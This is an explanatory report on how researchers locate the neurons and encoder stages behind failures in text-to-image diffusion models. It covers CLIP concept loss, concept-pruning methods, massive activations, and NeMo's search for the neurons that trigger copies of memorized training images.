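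CLIP's vectors all lean towards a shared average direction, and those with high entropy lean furthest, which makes them less distinctive. Hong and colleagues tested whether this affects concept loss by rotating the vectors without changing their length. Rotating them towards the shared direction raised the loss rate from 27.3% to 35.7%, and rotating them away lowered it to 22.3%. Equally large changes in random directions had almost no effect. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the vectors changed the images, but even the best rotation removed fewer than a fifth of the losses.

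In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues tested how the encoder links an object to its colour. When they prevented other tokens from attending to the colour word in the first attention layer, the rate of concept loss rose by 58.5 percentage points. The same change in a middle layer raised it by 1 point. Hiding words such as "a" and "and" in the first layer altered the encoder's output far more, but raised concept loss by only 1.5 points. CLIP evidently needs its first layer to carry the colour into the rest of the prompt. However, deliberately disrupting that layer does not show that ordinary failures begin there.

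Hong and colleagues used both findings to adjust the vectors. This raised an automatic score for correct colours from 0.594 to 0.700 in Stable Diffusion XL, which has only CLIP encoders, but only from 0.777 to 0.783 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which also has T5. T5 may make up for some of what CLIP loses, although the two models also differ in other ways.

The two sets of results are compatible. CLIP can clearly encode that a horse is unwanted, as the probes found, without clearly encoding which of two objects is blue. The faulty stage therefore has to be identified separately for each failure. When a model ignores "no", the evidence points to the image generator, but when a CLIP-based model leaves out a second object, the text encoder is at least partly at fault.

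Correcting a failure by changing one stage does not by itself show that the stage was faulty. Deleting "horse" from the prompt prevents the horse from appearing, though nothing was wrong with the prompt. Similarly, adjusting the text vectors might compensate for a weakness in the generator.

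## Scoring neurons and testing the candidates

A single layer of an image generator can have more than a thousand neurons, and probably only a few of them matter for a given failure. So researchers score every neuron by how likely it is to be involved, select the highest scorers, and change their activity to see whether the failure goes away. This approach predates current text-to-image models.

### Units behind visible flaws in an earlier kind of generator

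*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. These GANs took no prompt, and each had learned to produce one kind of scene, such as churches or living rooms. Bau and colleagues examined "units", the channels of a convolutional layer. Each unit is a neuron in this report's sense, with one value for each position in the image.

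Some of the generated images had obvious flaws. To find the units responsible, Bau and colleagues took a sample of 1,000 images and looked at the ten that activated each unit most strongly. In about ten minutes, they flagged 20 of the 512 units in one layer because their top images showed flaws. They then set those 20 units to zero.

They measured the effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two sets are more alike. Switching off the flagged units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. People judged the altered image more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons when the flagged units were off, and in 49.9% when the random ones were. The FID test used images on which the flagged units were highly active, so the improvement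 for a typical image was probably smaller.

Bau and colleagues also tried to replace the human inspection with a score. For each unit, they computed the FID of the 10,000 images that activated it most, out of 200,000. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were among the 20 that people had flagged.

### Using gradients: Cones

In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) developed a score for text-to-image models based on gradients. A gradient measures how much a quantity changes when one weight changes slightly. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight in the key and value layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4's attention.

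Their aim was to make the model draw a particular subject, such as one specific cat, from a few photos of it. They defined a loss $L$ that is low when the model reconstructs the photographed cat from a noisy version of the photo, given a prompt with a made-up name for it. A second term in the loss keeps the model's other cats as they were. If a weight $\theta$ shrinks by a small fraction $\delta$, the loss changes as follows:

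$$L\big((1-\delta)\theta\big) \approx L(\theta) - \delta\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Shrinking the weight therefore lowers the loss if $\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$ is positive. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 gives a product of 0.1, so shrinking it by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.001.

This estimate holds only for small changes, but the method sets weights all the way to zero. Liu and colleagues therefore check the product at several points along the way:

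1. Compute the gradient of the loss for all the weights.
2. Change each weight slightly, to $\theta^{k+1} = \theta^k\big(1 - \rho\,\theta^k\,\partial L/\partial\theta^k\big)$, where $\rho$ is a small constant.
3. Repeat these two steps $K$ times, adding up the products $\theta^k\,\partial L/\partial\theta^k$ for each weight.
4. Set a weight to zero if its sum exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

The method selected an average of 1.32% of the attention weights per subject. Setting those weights to zero let the model draw the subject in new settings without further training. Its images scored 0.725 for similarity to the photos, close to the 0.731 for DreamBooth, which retrains the whole model. The sets for a cat and a wooden pot shared only 2.42% of the selected weights in the layer that Liu and colleagues examined. Setting both sets to zero let the model draw the cat and the pot together.

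Switching off these weights makes the subject appear, so they can't be where the model stored it. The information about the cat comes from the photos and is encoded in the choice of which weights to switch off. The list of those weights takes up 1.43 MB, which is enough to hold a lot of detail about a cat.

The same criterion could help trace a failure if the loss measured the failure itself, such as how red the stop sign is. A positive product would then mean that shrinking the weight makes the sign less red. But a search through as many weights as *Cones* examines may find some combination of deletions that turns the sign white even if those weights were not the reason it was red.

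### Weight size and activity: ConceptPrune

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) uses a score that needs no gradients. It adapts the score from Wanda, which shrinks language models by deleting their least important weights. ConceptPrune instead deletes weights that are important for an unwanted concept, such as Van Gogh's style.

It works on the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. In these layers, a weight $W_{ij}$ carries the activity of intermediate neuron $j$ to output coordinate $i$. The score of that weight on a set of prompts $P$ is

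$$S_{ij}(P) = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert h_j(P)\rVert_2$$

Here $h_j(P)$ lists the activity of neuron $j$ for every prompt and image position. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values, so it measures the neuron's overall activity. The score is high when a large weight is applied to a strongly active neuron.

Chavhan and colleagues compute the score for target prompts, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh", and for matching reference prompts, such as "a cat", using the same seeds. They select a weight if it meets two conditions:

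- Its target score is in the top $k$% of the weights leading to the same output coordinate, with $k$ = 2 for styles and objects.
- Its target score is higher than its reference score.

They repeat the selection for roughly the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, then permanently set to zero every weight selected in at least one of those steps.

As an illustration, suppose two weights both have target scores in the top 2%:

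| Weight | Size | Target norm | Reference norm | Target score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Weights A and B both have a target score of 2.0, but only B scores higher on the target prompts than on the reference prompts, so the method deletes B and keeps A. Weight A matters as much for an ordinary cat as for a Van Gogh cat.

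The size of the weight is the same in both scores, so it cancels out of the second condition. That condition depends only on whether neuron $j$ is more active on the target prompts, and even a tiny increase satisfies it.

Chavhan and colleagues call each selected weight a "skilled neuron", but deleting one leaves intact the rest of the output from the neuron it belongs to. The selected weights made up 1% to 3% of the feed-forward weights considered, or about 0.12% of all the model's weights.

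Deleting them removed several kinds of concept:

- For five artists' styles, the average similarity between the images and prompts naming the artist's paintings fell from 42.1 to 26.9. The best of four rival methods reached 28.4.
- For ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the deleted object in 1.8% of images that should have shown it, and the other nine in 80.4%.
- On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the number that led to nudity fell from 796 to 47.
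- For 35 professions, deleting "male" or "female" weights reversed the apparent gender of the person in 87% of cases on average.

The deletions also had side effects. Removing the English springer, a dog breed, also removed some related breeds, and deleting the gender weights sometimes removed the whole person. On ordinary captions, the model's FID worsened from 14.5 to 16.9. The deletions were also incomplete, since prompts designed to get around them still produced nudity in 64.8% of attempts.

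### Narrowing the search to layers first: LocoGen

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, searched for the relevant layers before looking at neurons. Their method, LocoGen, gives a few cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. To find the layers that control Van Gogh's style, for example, it gives the chosen layers "a house in the style of a painting" and the rest "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the style disappears, it depends on the text reaching the chosen layers.

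LocoGen tests only groups of neighbouring layers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, which gives 15 neighbouring pairs to test instead of all 120 possible pairs. For each group, Basu and colleagues generate images for a set of prompts and use CLIPScore to measure how well the images match the original prompts. For styles and objects, they select the group with the lowest average score. They start with single layers and enlarge the group until the score falls below a set threshold.

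In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects. In Stable Diffusion XL, three of 70 layers controlled style. In DeepFloyd, the location of the controlling layers changed with the prompt. The layers controlling the face of "the British monarch" started at layer 6, but those for "the president of the United States" started at layer 12.

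Five people checked 132 pairs of images and saw at least some of the intended change in 92.58% of cases. This is a lenient standard, because it counts every rating above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. For styles, only 37.5% of ratings were 4 or 5, so the altered layers often left part of the style in place.

Basu and colleagues then looked for individual neurons in the layers that control style. These are whole neurons of the key and value layers, not single weights. They compared each neuron's activity on prompts with and without the artist's name and ranked the neurons by the absolute value of a z-score. The usual z-score for a difference between two groups is

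$$z_j = \frac{\bar{a}_j - \bar{b}_j}{\sqrt{s_{a,j}^2/N_1 + s_{b,j}^2/N_2}}$$

where $\bar{a}_j$ and $\bar{b}_j$ are neuron $j$'s average activity on the $N_1$ prompts with the artist's name and the $N_2$ prompts without it, and $s_{a,j}$ and $s_{b,j}$ are the standard deviations. A high absolute value means that the difference is large compared with the neuron's usual variation.

Basu and colleagues switched off the top 30, 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons for each of six artists. Switching off more neurons removed more of the artist's style but also lowered image quality. They suggest that some of these neurons also carry information about other attributes.

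This experiment leaves doubt about how specific the neurons are. A lower CLIPScore can mean that the style is gone or that the image is worse overall. Basu and colleagues also ranked and tested the neurons using the same scene descriptions, so their results can't show how well the selected neurons would work on new scenes.

### Four tests for a candidate

A high score only makes a neuron a candidate. Suppose a search has selected 20 neurons as the cause of red signs in response to "a white stop sign". Four tests can show whether the failure really depends on them:

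| Test | Change | Result that supports the 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Switch them off for "a white stop sign" | Most signs are now white |
| Sufficiency | Activate them for "a white road sign" | Many signs are now red |
| Specificity | Switch them off for unrelated prompts | The images are as good as before |
| Random control | Switch off 20 random neurons for "a white stop sign" | The signs are still red |

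To test whether the neurons are necessary for the failure, it is better to count pictures with a white sign than pictures without a red one. Switching off the neurons may remove the red sign only by ruining the picture, which doesn't correct the failure.

A negative result is also hard to interpret, because other neurons may have the same effect. Bau and colleagues found 20 units for each of several objects in a GAN that generates conference rooms. Switching them off removed most people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. They suggest that tables and chairs are essential to how the GAN represents a conference room. Alternatively, other units may also help to draw them.

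To test sufficiency, Bau and colleagues chose places in church scenes and set 20 door-linked units there to their average value for doors. New doors appeared on buildings, in a size and style that matched each building, but not in the sky or on trees. The units' effect therefore depended on the rest of the network, so a test of the stop sign neurons should use scenes where a red sign would be plausible.

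Bau and colleagues combined necessity and sufficiency into one number, the average causal effect of a set of units $U$ on an object $c$:

$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here $x_i$ is the image with the units activated, $x_a$ is the image with them switched off, and $s_c$ measures how much of the object a segmentation network finds. They also used this formula to search for units. There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, so they gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1 and used gradients to find the strengths with the greatest effect. A penalty kept the total strength small.

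The combined number can hide a failed test. If doors cover 1% of the image normally, 5% with the units activated, and still 1% with them switched off, the combined effect is 4 percentage points even though the units aren't necessary for doors. Reporting the two tests separately is therefore more informative.

Testing specificity requires prompts chosen to expose likely side effects. For the stop sign, these should include prompts for a fire engine and for a stop sign with no colour specified, both of which should stay red. If the fire engine also turns white, the 20 neurons may represent red in general. As a more demanding check, Chavhan and colleagues reversed their second condition and deleted weights that scored lower on the Van Gogh prompts than on the reference prompts. In their example images, the object disappeared but the style remained. Deleting the two sets of weights therefore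 had different effects, which general damage to the model would not explain.

The random control is stronger with many random sets than with one. With 19 random sets, for example, candidates that were no better than random would outperform all of them only one time in 20. The random neurons should also come from the same layer as the candidates and be similarly active. Otherwise most of them may be nearly inactive, and switching off inactive neurons changes little.

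### Why high activity is not enough

High activity doesn't satisfy any of the four tests. A neuron may be active because the image already contains a red sign, and so respond to the failure rather than cause it. The next layer may give the neuron's activity little weight, or other neurons may cancel it out. The neuron may also be highly active on every image, with or without a stop sign.

The images that activate a neuron most can also give a false impression of what it responds to. Bau and colleagues describe a unit that people labelled "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images. But in an automatic comparison with the objects in 1,000 images, the unit matched ceilings best.

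Comparing activity between two sets of prompts, as ConceptPrune and LocoGen do, excludes neurons that are equally active on both. A related comparison, used to search for the neurons behind copied images, selects neurons whose activity on a copied image's caption is far outside its normal range. These comparisons produce better candidates, but they only measure correlation. An artist's name in a prompt, for example, may change the activity of many neurons that have little effect on the image's style.

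### Channels that every image depends on

Research on newer models shows that high activity can be misleading. In diffusion transformers, each token has a vector, called the hidden state, that passes from one block to the next. A few of its channels are far more active than the rest, a pattern known as massive activations.

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, examined them in Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. In Stable Diffusion 3, channel 810 was extremely active at every image position. Its activity stayed at about 150 across 1,000 different prompts but grew as the image became less noisy. The reason lies in how each block updates the hidden state $z$:

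$$z^{k+1} = z^k + \alpha_k\,D_k(z^k, t)$$

Here $D_k$ is the output of block $k$, and $\alpha_k$ contains a scaling factor for each channel. A small network computes these factors from the denoising step and the prompt. The factor for channel 810 was especially large and depended mainly on the step.

Gan and colleagues then disrupted the massive activations in one layer of Stable Diffusion 3. The images kept the same objects, colours and layout but lost fine detail, such as the texture of eyes and hair. The altered images scored higher than the originals 51.2% of the time on CLIPScore, but only 2.8% of the time on HPSv2.1, which is more sensitive to quality.

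Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, reached a different conclusion about what these channels do. They ranked the channels in five models, including FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, by the absolute value of their average activity. Setting the top channels to zero in every layer and at every step sharply reduced both image quality and agreement with the prompt, while doing the same to an equal number of the least active channels had little effect.

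Turri and colleagues also generated two images from the same noise with different prompts and copied the activity of the top channels from one into the other, within the region of the main subject. The result combined content from both prompts, which they take as evidence that the massive activations carry the meaning of the prompt. In most of the models, they copied 1,024 channels, about a third of the 3,072 in FLUX.1, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a few very active channels.

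Their comparison with other channels gives mixed support for this view. They scored each combined image by multiplying its similarities to the two originals. In Qwen-Image, copying the most active channels gave a score of 18.0, compared with 4.0 for random channels. In FLUX.2 Klein, however, the most active, random and least active channels all scored about 19, so the most active channels evidently had no special role in carrying the content.

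*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that massive activations mainly support fine detail and are not the main carrier of the prompt's meaning. It also reports that disrupting the same number of other channels has a much weaker effect. Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the intervention. If only one layer is disrupted, later blocks can add activity back to the same channels, but not if every layer sets those channels to zero. And a collapsed image will match its prompt poorly even if the missing channels carried nothing specific to that prompt.

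Whichever view is right, these channels would be poor candidates for the cause of a red stop sign. A ranking by activity would put them at the top for almost any failure. Switching them off throughout the model might remove the red sign by ruining the image, so they could appear to pass a careless test of necessity. They would also pass a comparison with random or inactive channels, which affect images much less. The test of specificity would reveal the mistake, because pictures of cats and fire engines would get worse too.

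Comparing target and reference prompts may not be enough to exclude such channels. Suppose a neuron has a norm of 151 on target prompts and 150 on reference prompts, with a weight of 0.2. Its ConceptPrune scores are 30.2 and 30.0, so it meets the second condition, and its high target score would probably also meet the first. Weight B in the earlier example would rank far below it, although the activity behind B was five times as strong on target prompts as on reference prompts. This case is hypothetical because the studies of massive activations examined the hidden state of diffusion transformers, while ConceptPrune scores activity inside the feed-forward layers of a U-Net.

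Requiring a minimum ratio between the two scores would exclude this neuron. A z-score might not, because an increase from 150 to 151 can produce a very high z-score if the neuron's activity hardly varies.

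## Neurons that trigger copies of training images

Copied training images are a convenient failure to trace because the wrong output is one known picture, it appears on nearly every seed, and software can measure how closely a new image matches it. NeMo (Hintersdorf et al., 2024) uses these properties to search for the neurons responsible in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It selects neurons by a z-score, switches them off, and discards those that don't affect the copying.

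### Verbatim and template copies

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, searched the captions of the two million most duplicated training images for ones that made Stable Diffusion copy. For some captions, the model reproduced the caption's own training image, and for others it reproduced an image that belonged to a different caption. For a third group, it copied all but one region of a training image. For example, carpet sellers show the same room with different carpets, and the model copies the room but varies the colour of the floor.

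Later studies mostly distinguish two kinds of copying. In verbatim memorization, the model reliably reproduces a training image almost pixel for pixel. In template memorization, it reproduces only part of the image, such as the layout, the background or an object, and the rest varies.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, used 500 of Webster's captions as a test set, and Hintersdorf and colleagues adopted the same 500. They sorted them with SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), a network that turns each image into a vector. The SSCD score of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $a$ and $b$:

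$$\mathrm{SSCD} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Identical images score 1. For ordinary captions, whose training images the model does not copy, *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.17 between the generated and training images. Hintersdorf and colleagues generated ten images per caption and compared each with the caption's training image. They labelled the caption "verbatim" if the highest score exceeded 0.7, and "template" otherwise.

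Under this rule, "template" means everything that failed the verbatim test. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) points out that Webster labelled only 345 of the 500 captions as producing copies of any kind. It also reports that some of the 500 captions produce a copy only on certain seeds, some give badly degraded images, and some copy a picture other than the intended one. The template results therefore describe a mixed group, and the verbatim results are more trustworthy.

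### The signal in the first denoising step

Wen and colleagues observed that the starting noise hardly affects what the model draws from a memorized caption. The text pulls every seed towards the same picture from the first denoising step. They used the strength of this pull to detect copying. Using only the first step on one seed, their method caught 76% of the 500 memorized captions and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones.

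NeMo detects the pull by comparing seeds. For each seed it runs one denoising step and subtracts the starting noise from the network's noise estimate:

$$\delta = \epsilon_\theta(x_T, T, y) - x_T$$

This difference contains a faint picture. The training formula $x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$ lets us convert any noise estimate into a guess $\hat{x}_0$ at the finished latent. Solving it for the noise at step $T$ and subtracting $x_T$ gives

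$$\delta = -\sqrt{\frac{\bar{\alpha}_T}{1-\bar{\alpha}_T}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_T}} - 1\right)x_T \approx -\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_T}\;\hat{x}_0$$

At the first step $\bar{\alpha}_T$ is close to 0, so the factor in front of $x_T$ is much smaller than the one in front of $\hat{x}_0$. This makes $\delta$ roughly the network's prediction of the final image multiplied by a small negative number. In the examples from Hintersdorf and colleagues, the differences for memorized captions already resemble the final image in structure, while those for ordinary captions have no clear structure.

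Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) explain in *How Diffusion Models Memorize* why the guess can be right so early. If $x^\star$ is the latent of a training image, the error of the guess depends on the training loss for that image and its caption:

$$\|\hat{x}_0 - x^\star\|^2 = \frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_T}{\bar{\alpha}_T}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2$$

The fraction is large at the first step, so the loss has to be extremely low for the guess to be close to the training image. Kim and colleagues prove that when the loss is that low, the guess is close with high probability, even from pure noise. An ordinary caption fits many pictures, so the best guess is a blurred average of them, which is probably faint enough for the differences between seeds to remain visible.

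To compare the seeds, NeMo rescales each $\delta$ to run from 0 to 1 and computes the structural similarity (SSIM) of two of them, $i$ and $j$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_i\mu_j + C_1}{\mu_i^2 + \mu_j^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{ij} + C_2}{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 + C_2}$$

- $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the average values of the two differences.
- $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are their variances, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is their covariance, which is high when both are bright and dark in the same places.
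- $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by a number near zero.

The score is 1 for identical patterns. Hintersdorf and colleagues ran ten seeds for each of 50,000 ordinary captions and kept each caption's highest score among all pairs of seeds. These maxima averaged 0.358 with a standard deviation of 0.070. The researchers set the threshold for copying at 0.428, one standard deviation above the average.

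### The search, step by step

NeMo searches only seven of the U-Net's 16 cross-attention value layers, six in the down-blocks and one in the middle block. Hintersdorf and colleagues chose them after setting whole layers to zero, one at a time, for 100 memorized captions. The first and seventh value layers had the largest effect on copying, and the nine in the up-blocks had almost none. Zeroing some cross-attention key layers also reduced copying, but it often produced images that no longer matched the caption.

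For one memorized caption, the search runs as follows:

1. Take each neuron's mean activity $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over ordinary captions. Its activity $a$ on a caption is the average of its absolute values over all token positions.
2. Compute the neuron's z-score on the memorized caption, $z = (a - \mu)/\sigma$.
3. Switch off every neuron whose z-score is above 5 or below −5, run the first denoising step on ten seeds, and compute the structural similarity.
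4. If the similarity is still above 0.428, lower the threshold to 4.75 and also switch off the most active neuron in each layer. If that fails, go to 4.5 and the two most active neurons in each layer, and so on.
5. Once the similarity is low enough, turn one layer's candidates back on while the rest stay off. If the similarity stays below 0.428, those candidates are false positives, so leave them on. Repeat for each layer.
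6. Test the remaining neurons one by one in the same way.

An example with invented numbers shows why step 4 uses two criteria. Neuron A has a mean activity of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05 on ordinary captions, and an activity of 0.70 on the memorized one. Its z-score is (0.70 − 0.40)/0.05 = 6, so the search switches it off at once. Neuron B has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.20. Its activity on the memorized caption is higher than A's, at 0.90, but its z-score is only (0.90 − 0.40)/0.20 = 2.5. The threshold would have to fall eleven times to reach it. But neuron B may well be among the most active in its layer, and then the second criterion finds it sooner. When Hintersdorf and colleagues removed the second criterion, the search switched off a median of 11 neurons instead of 4 for verbatim captions, and copying decreased slightly less.

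Steps 5 and 6 remove most of the remaining candidates, reducing the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim captions and from 674.5 to 21 for template captions. The finished images are about equally free of copies with or without these steps, so most of the neurons with unusual activity had nothing to do with the copying.

In the pseudocode from Hintersdorf and colleagues, the stopping rule compares the first steps taken with neurons off to those of the intact model, but not to one another across seeds. The search therefore ends when the model no longer moves toward its original picture, even if every seed now moves toward the same new one. Ruling this out requires checking the finished images.

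### What switching off the neurons did

Hintersdorf and colleagues generated ten images per caption from seeds they had not used in the search. The table gives the median SSCD score for three comparisons: each image with the caption's training image, each image with the one the intact model makes from the same seed, and images from different seeds with each other.

| Captions | Neurons off (median) | With training image | With intact model's image | Between seeds |
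|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | none | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Verbatim | 4 random | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Verbatim | 4 found by NeMo | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Template | none | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Template | 21 random | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Template | 21 found by NeMo | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

For verbatim captions, switching off a handful of neurons turned near-identical copies into varied images that no longer resembled the original. The images still matched their captions about as well, with a CLIP score of 0.31 instead of 0.32, so a breakdown in image quality doesn't explain why the copies disappeared. Switching off random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. By the previous section's standards for a candidate neuron, this is good evidence that these neurons are necessary for the copying.

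The medians hide cases in which copying persists. When Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo again on verbatim captions, similarity to the training image fell from 0.90 to only 0.33, and the model still copied 20% of the images on at least one of ten seeds. Hintersdorf and colleagues also describe a few captions, mainly template ones, for which the search selected more than 100 neurons but copying continued.

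Copying survived a moderate reduction in the neurons' activity but dropped sharply with larger reductions. For verbatim captions, the median similarity was 0.83 in the intact model, 0.79 with the neurons at 75% of their normal activity, 0.62 at 50%, 0.20 at 25% and 0.09 at zero. Reversing the sign of the activity did not lower the similarity further. One would expect this pattern if the neurons help to start a process that needs a minimum input.

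### How to read the neuron counts

The search ended with a single neuron for 28 verbatim captions. Five or fewer neurons were enough for two-thirds of the verbatim captions and about 30% of the template ones. Roughly a third of the template captions needed 50 or more.

Even when the search finds only one neuron, others may take part in the copying. Suppose a copy appears only when neurons A and B are both active, so switching off either one prevents it. The search begins with both off. When it turns A back on, no copy appears, so it discards A as a false positive. When it then turns B back on as well, the copy returns, so only B remains on the list. The final set is therefore a small group of neurons whose removal interrupts the copying, but it may leave out others that are just as necessary.

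Because the search tests the earliest layers first, it would tend to discard early neurons in cases like this one. The verbatim neurons were still found mostly in the first value layers, so the search order doesn't explain their concentration there.

The counts also depend on the settings, so the exact figure of 4 for verbatim copies has no special meaning, though "a few neurons" is a fair summary. Hintersdorf and colleagues tried similarity thresholds from 0.288 to 0.498, and the median for verbatim captions ranged from 10.5 neurons down to 3, with little difference in the resulting images. Running the search with guidance, as in normal image generation, cut the template median from 21 to 6.

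To check for false alarms, Hintersdorf and colleagues ran the search on 500 ordinary captions. It found no neurons for 442 of them and a median of 62 for the other 58, far more than for captions that do trigger copies. A threshold only one standard deviation above the average will flag some ordinary captions, so a long list of neurons is weak evidence that a caption is memorized.

### Effects on other images

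To measure side effects, Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off more and more of the neurons they had found, starting with those the search had selected most often. They then generated images for everyday captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. FID and KID, a related quality measure, stayed almost constant with up to 750 neurons switched off.

They stayed just as constant with 750 random neurons turned off. The value layers evidently tolerate the loss of many neurons, regardless of which ones. With 50 neurons turned off, the output of each affected attention layer still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with its normal output on ordinary captions.

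This test measures average quality and can easily miss specific losses. If one neuron matters for podcast covers, testing on a few thousand photographs of kitchens and street scenes will not reveal it. A stricter test would check whether the model can still draw podcast covers from new captions for covers it has not memorized.

### Why the score says little about template copies

For template captions, similarity to the training image was 0.04 before any neurons were switched off and 0.05 afterwards. The initial similarity was already too low to drop meaningfully, so these values don't show whether copying stopped.

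The carpet advertisements show how a copy can score so low. The score compares the generated image with the one training image that belongs to the caption, but Webster found that template captions and images match many to many. Given the caption for one carpet, the model may reproduce the photograph that belongs to another caption, or a room with a floor colour found in none of the photographs. A low score then means only that the model did not copy the photograph that belongs to the caption it was given.

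Hintersdorf and colleagues therefore rely on similarity to the intact model's image, which fell from 1.00 to 0.05. This shows that the selected neurons affect the picture, since random ones left it unchanged. But the score would also fall if the model switched from one carpet photograph to another, or kept the room and changed everything in front of it. Variety between seeds doesn't show whether the model still copies either, because by SSCD the template images were already about as varied before the change (0.17) as the verbatim ones were after it (0.16).

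Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on NeMo, built a more suitable measure in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They compared the foreground and background of each image separately, using a multi-scale version of structural similarity. They also compared every generated image with all 498 memorized training images that they could still download, to catch copies of images paired with a different caption. One caption led to copies of as many as 17 different training images over 20 generations.

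By this measure, NeMo eliminated over 90% of verbatim copies and most copied backgrounds, but copied foregrounds persisted. These may be more serious for a copyright holder, because the foreground usually contains the picture's main object or person. Di and colleagues also found that SSCD can miss a copy that is nearly identical overall but differs in a small region.

### Neurons that several images share

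Some neurons appeared in the results for many captions. Neurons 25 and 221 in the first value layer, which are linked to pictures of people and to podcast covers, together account for 17% of the verbatim captions. Switching off neurons 507 and 517 in the third value layer stops template copies of several iPhone cases.

Hintersdorf and colleagues use one of the podcast covers, for a programme called "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz", as their main example. The initial selection for its caption includes neurons 221, 124 and 362. If neuron 221 stored this cover, it would have to store the others as well. But a value neuron in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only 768 weights, one for each coordinate of a text vector, while the latent of a single image has 16,384 numbers.

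Neuron 221 also cannot determine on its own which cover appears, because it contributes only one number per token. Other neurons must carry the information that distinguishes one podcast from another. Neuron 221 may carry something that the podcast captions have in common, while the whole pattern of values across neurons selects the picture. Removing a strong component changes the pattern so much that it no longer leads to the training image.

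Changing the caption can also prevent copying. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that adding four random tokens to verbatim captions lowered similarity to the training image to 0.09, the same as switching off the neurons. Adding one token lowered it only to 0.59. Copying can thus continue after a small change to the caption, much as it can continue after the neurons lose a quarter of their activity.

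### How a caption becomes tied to an image

Wen and colleagues found that changing the two most influential tokens of a caption can stop the model from copying a training image, while extensive changes to the other tokens do not. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) similarly reports that hiding the 60% of tokens that received the least cross-attention barely changed the copies.

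Kim and No trace the link further, to vectors that don't belong to any word. CLIP's text encoder always outputs 77 vectors, so Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the unused positions after a short caption by repeating the marker that ends the text. CLIP is trained so that the vector at that marker summarizes the whole caption, and the vectors at the repeats are nearly identical to it. The known memorized captions all have fewer than 40 tokens, so each comes with more than 30 near-copies of its summary.

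To find out which vectors matter, Kim and No set groups of them to zero for 458 captions that reliably produce copies. They compared the results with the model's normal output:

| Vectors set to zero | SSCD score with normal output |
|---|---|
| The single end marker | 0.95 |
| All the words | 0.42 |
| All the repeated markers | 0.07 |

Removing the repeated markers makes the copy disappear, but much of it survives when the words are removed. The comparison is somewhat unequal because a short caption has far more repeated markers than words. Still, it suggests that the influential words act mainly through CLIP's summary of them.

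This would also explain how a few neurons can have such a strong effect. Cross-attention takes a weighted average of the tokens' values, so fifty tokens with nearly the same value act like one token with their combined attention weight. A neuron that responds strongly to the summary therefore affects the image through all fifty. NeMo's z-score averages a neuron's activity over token positions, and for a short caption most of these positions hold a copy of the summary, so a high score probably reflects the whole caption more than any one word, such as "podcast".

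Kim and No argue that the repeats are the main reason Stable Diffusion 1.4 copies so much more than version 2.1, which fills the empty positions with a neutral token. But the developers of version 2 also removed duplicate images from the training data. Webster extracted 71 exact copies from version 1 and 4 from version 2, and the number of template copies fell from 45 to 21. Both changes could have contributed to the drop, and nobody has trained a model with only one of them.

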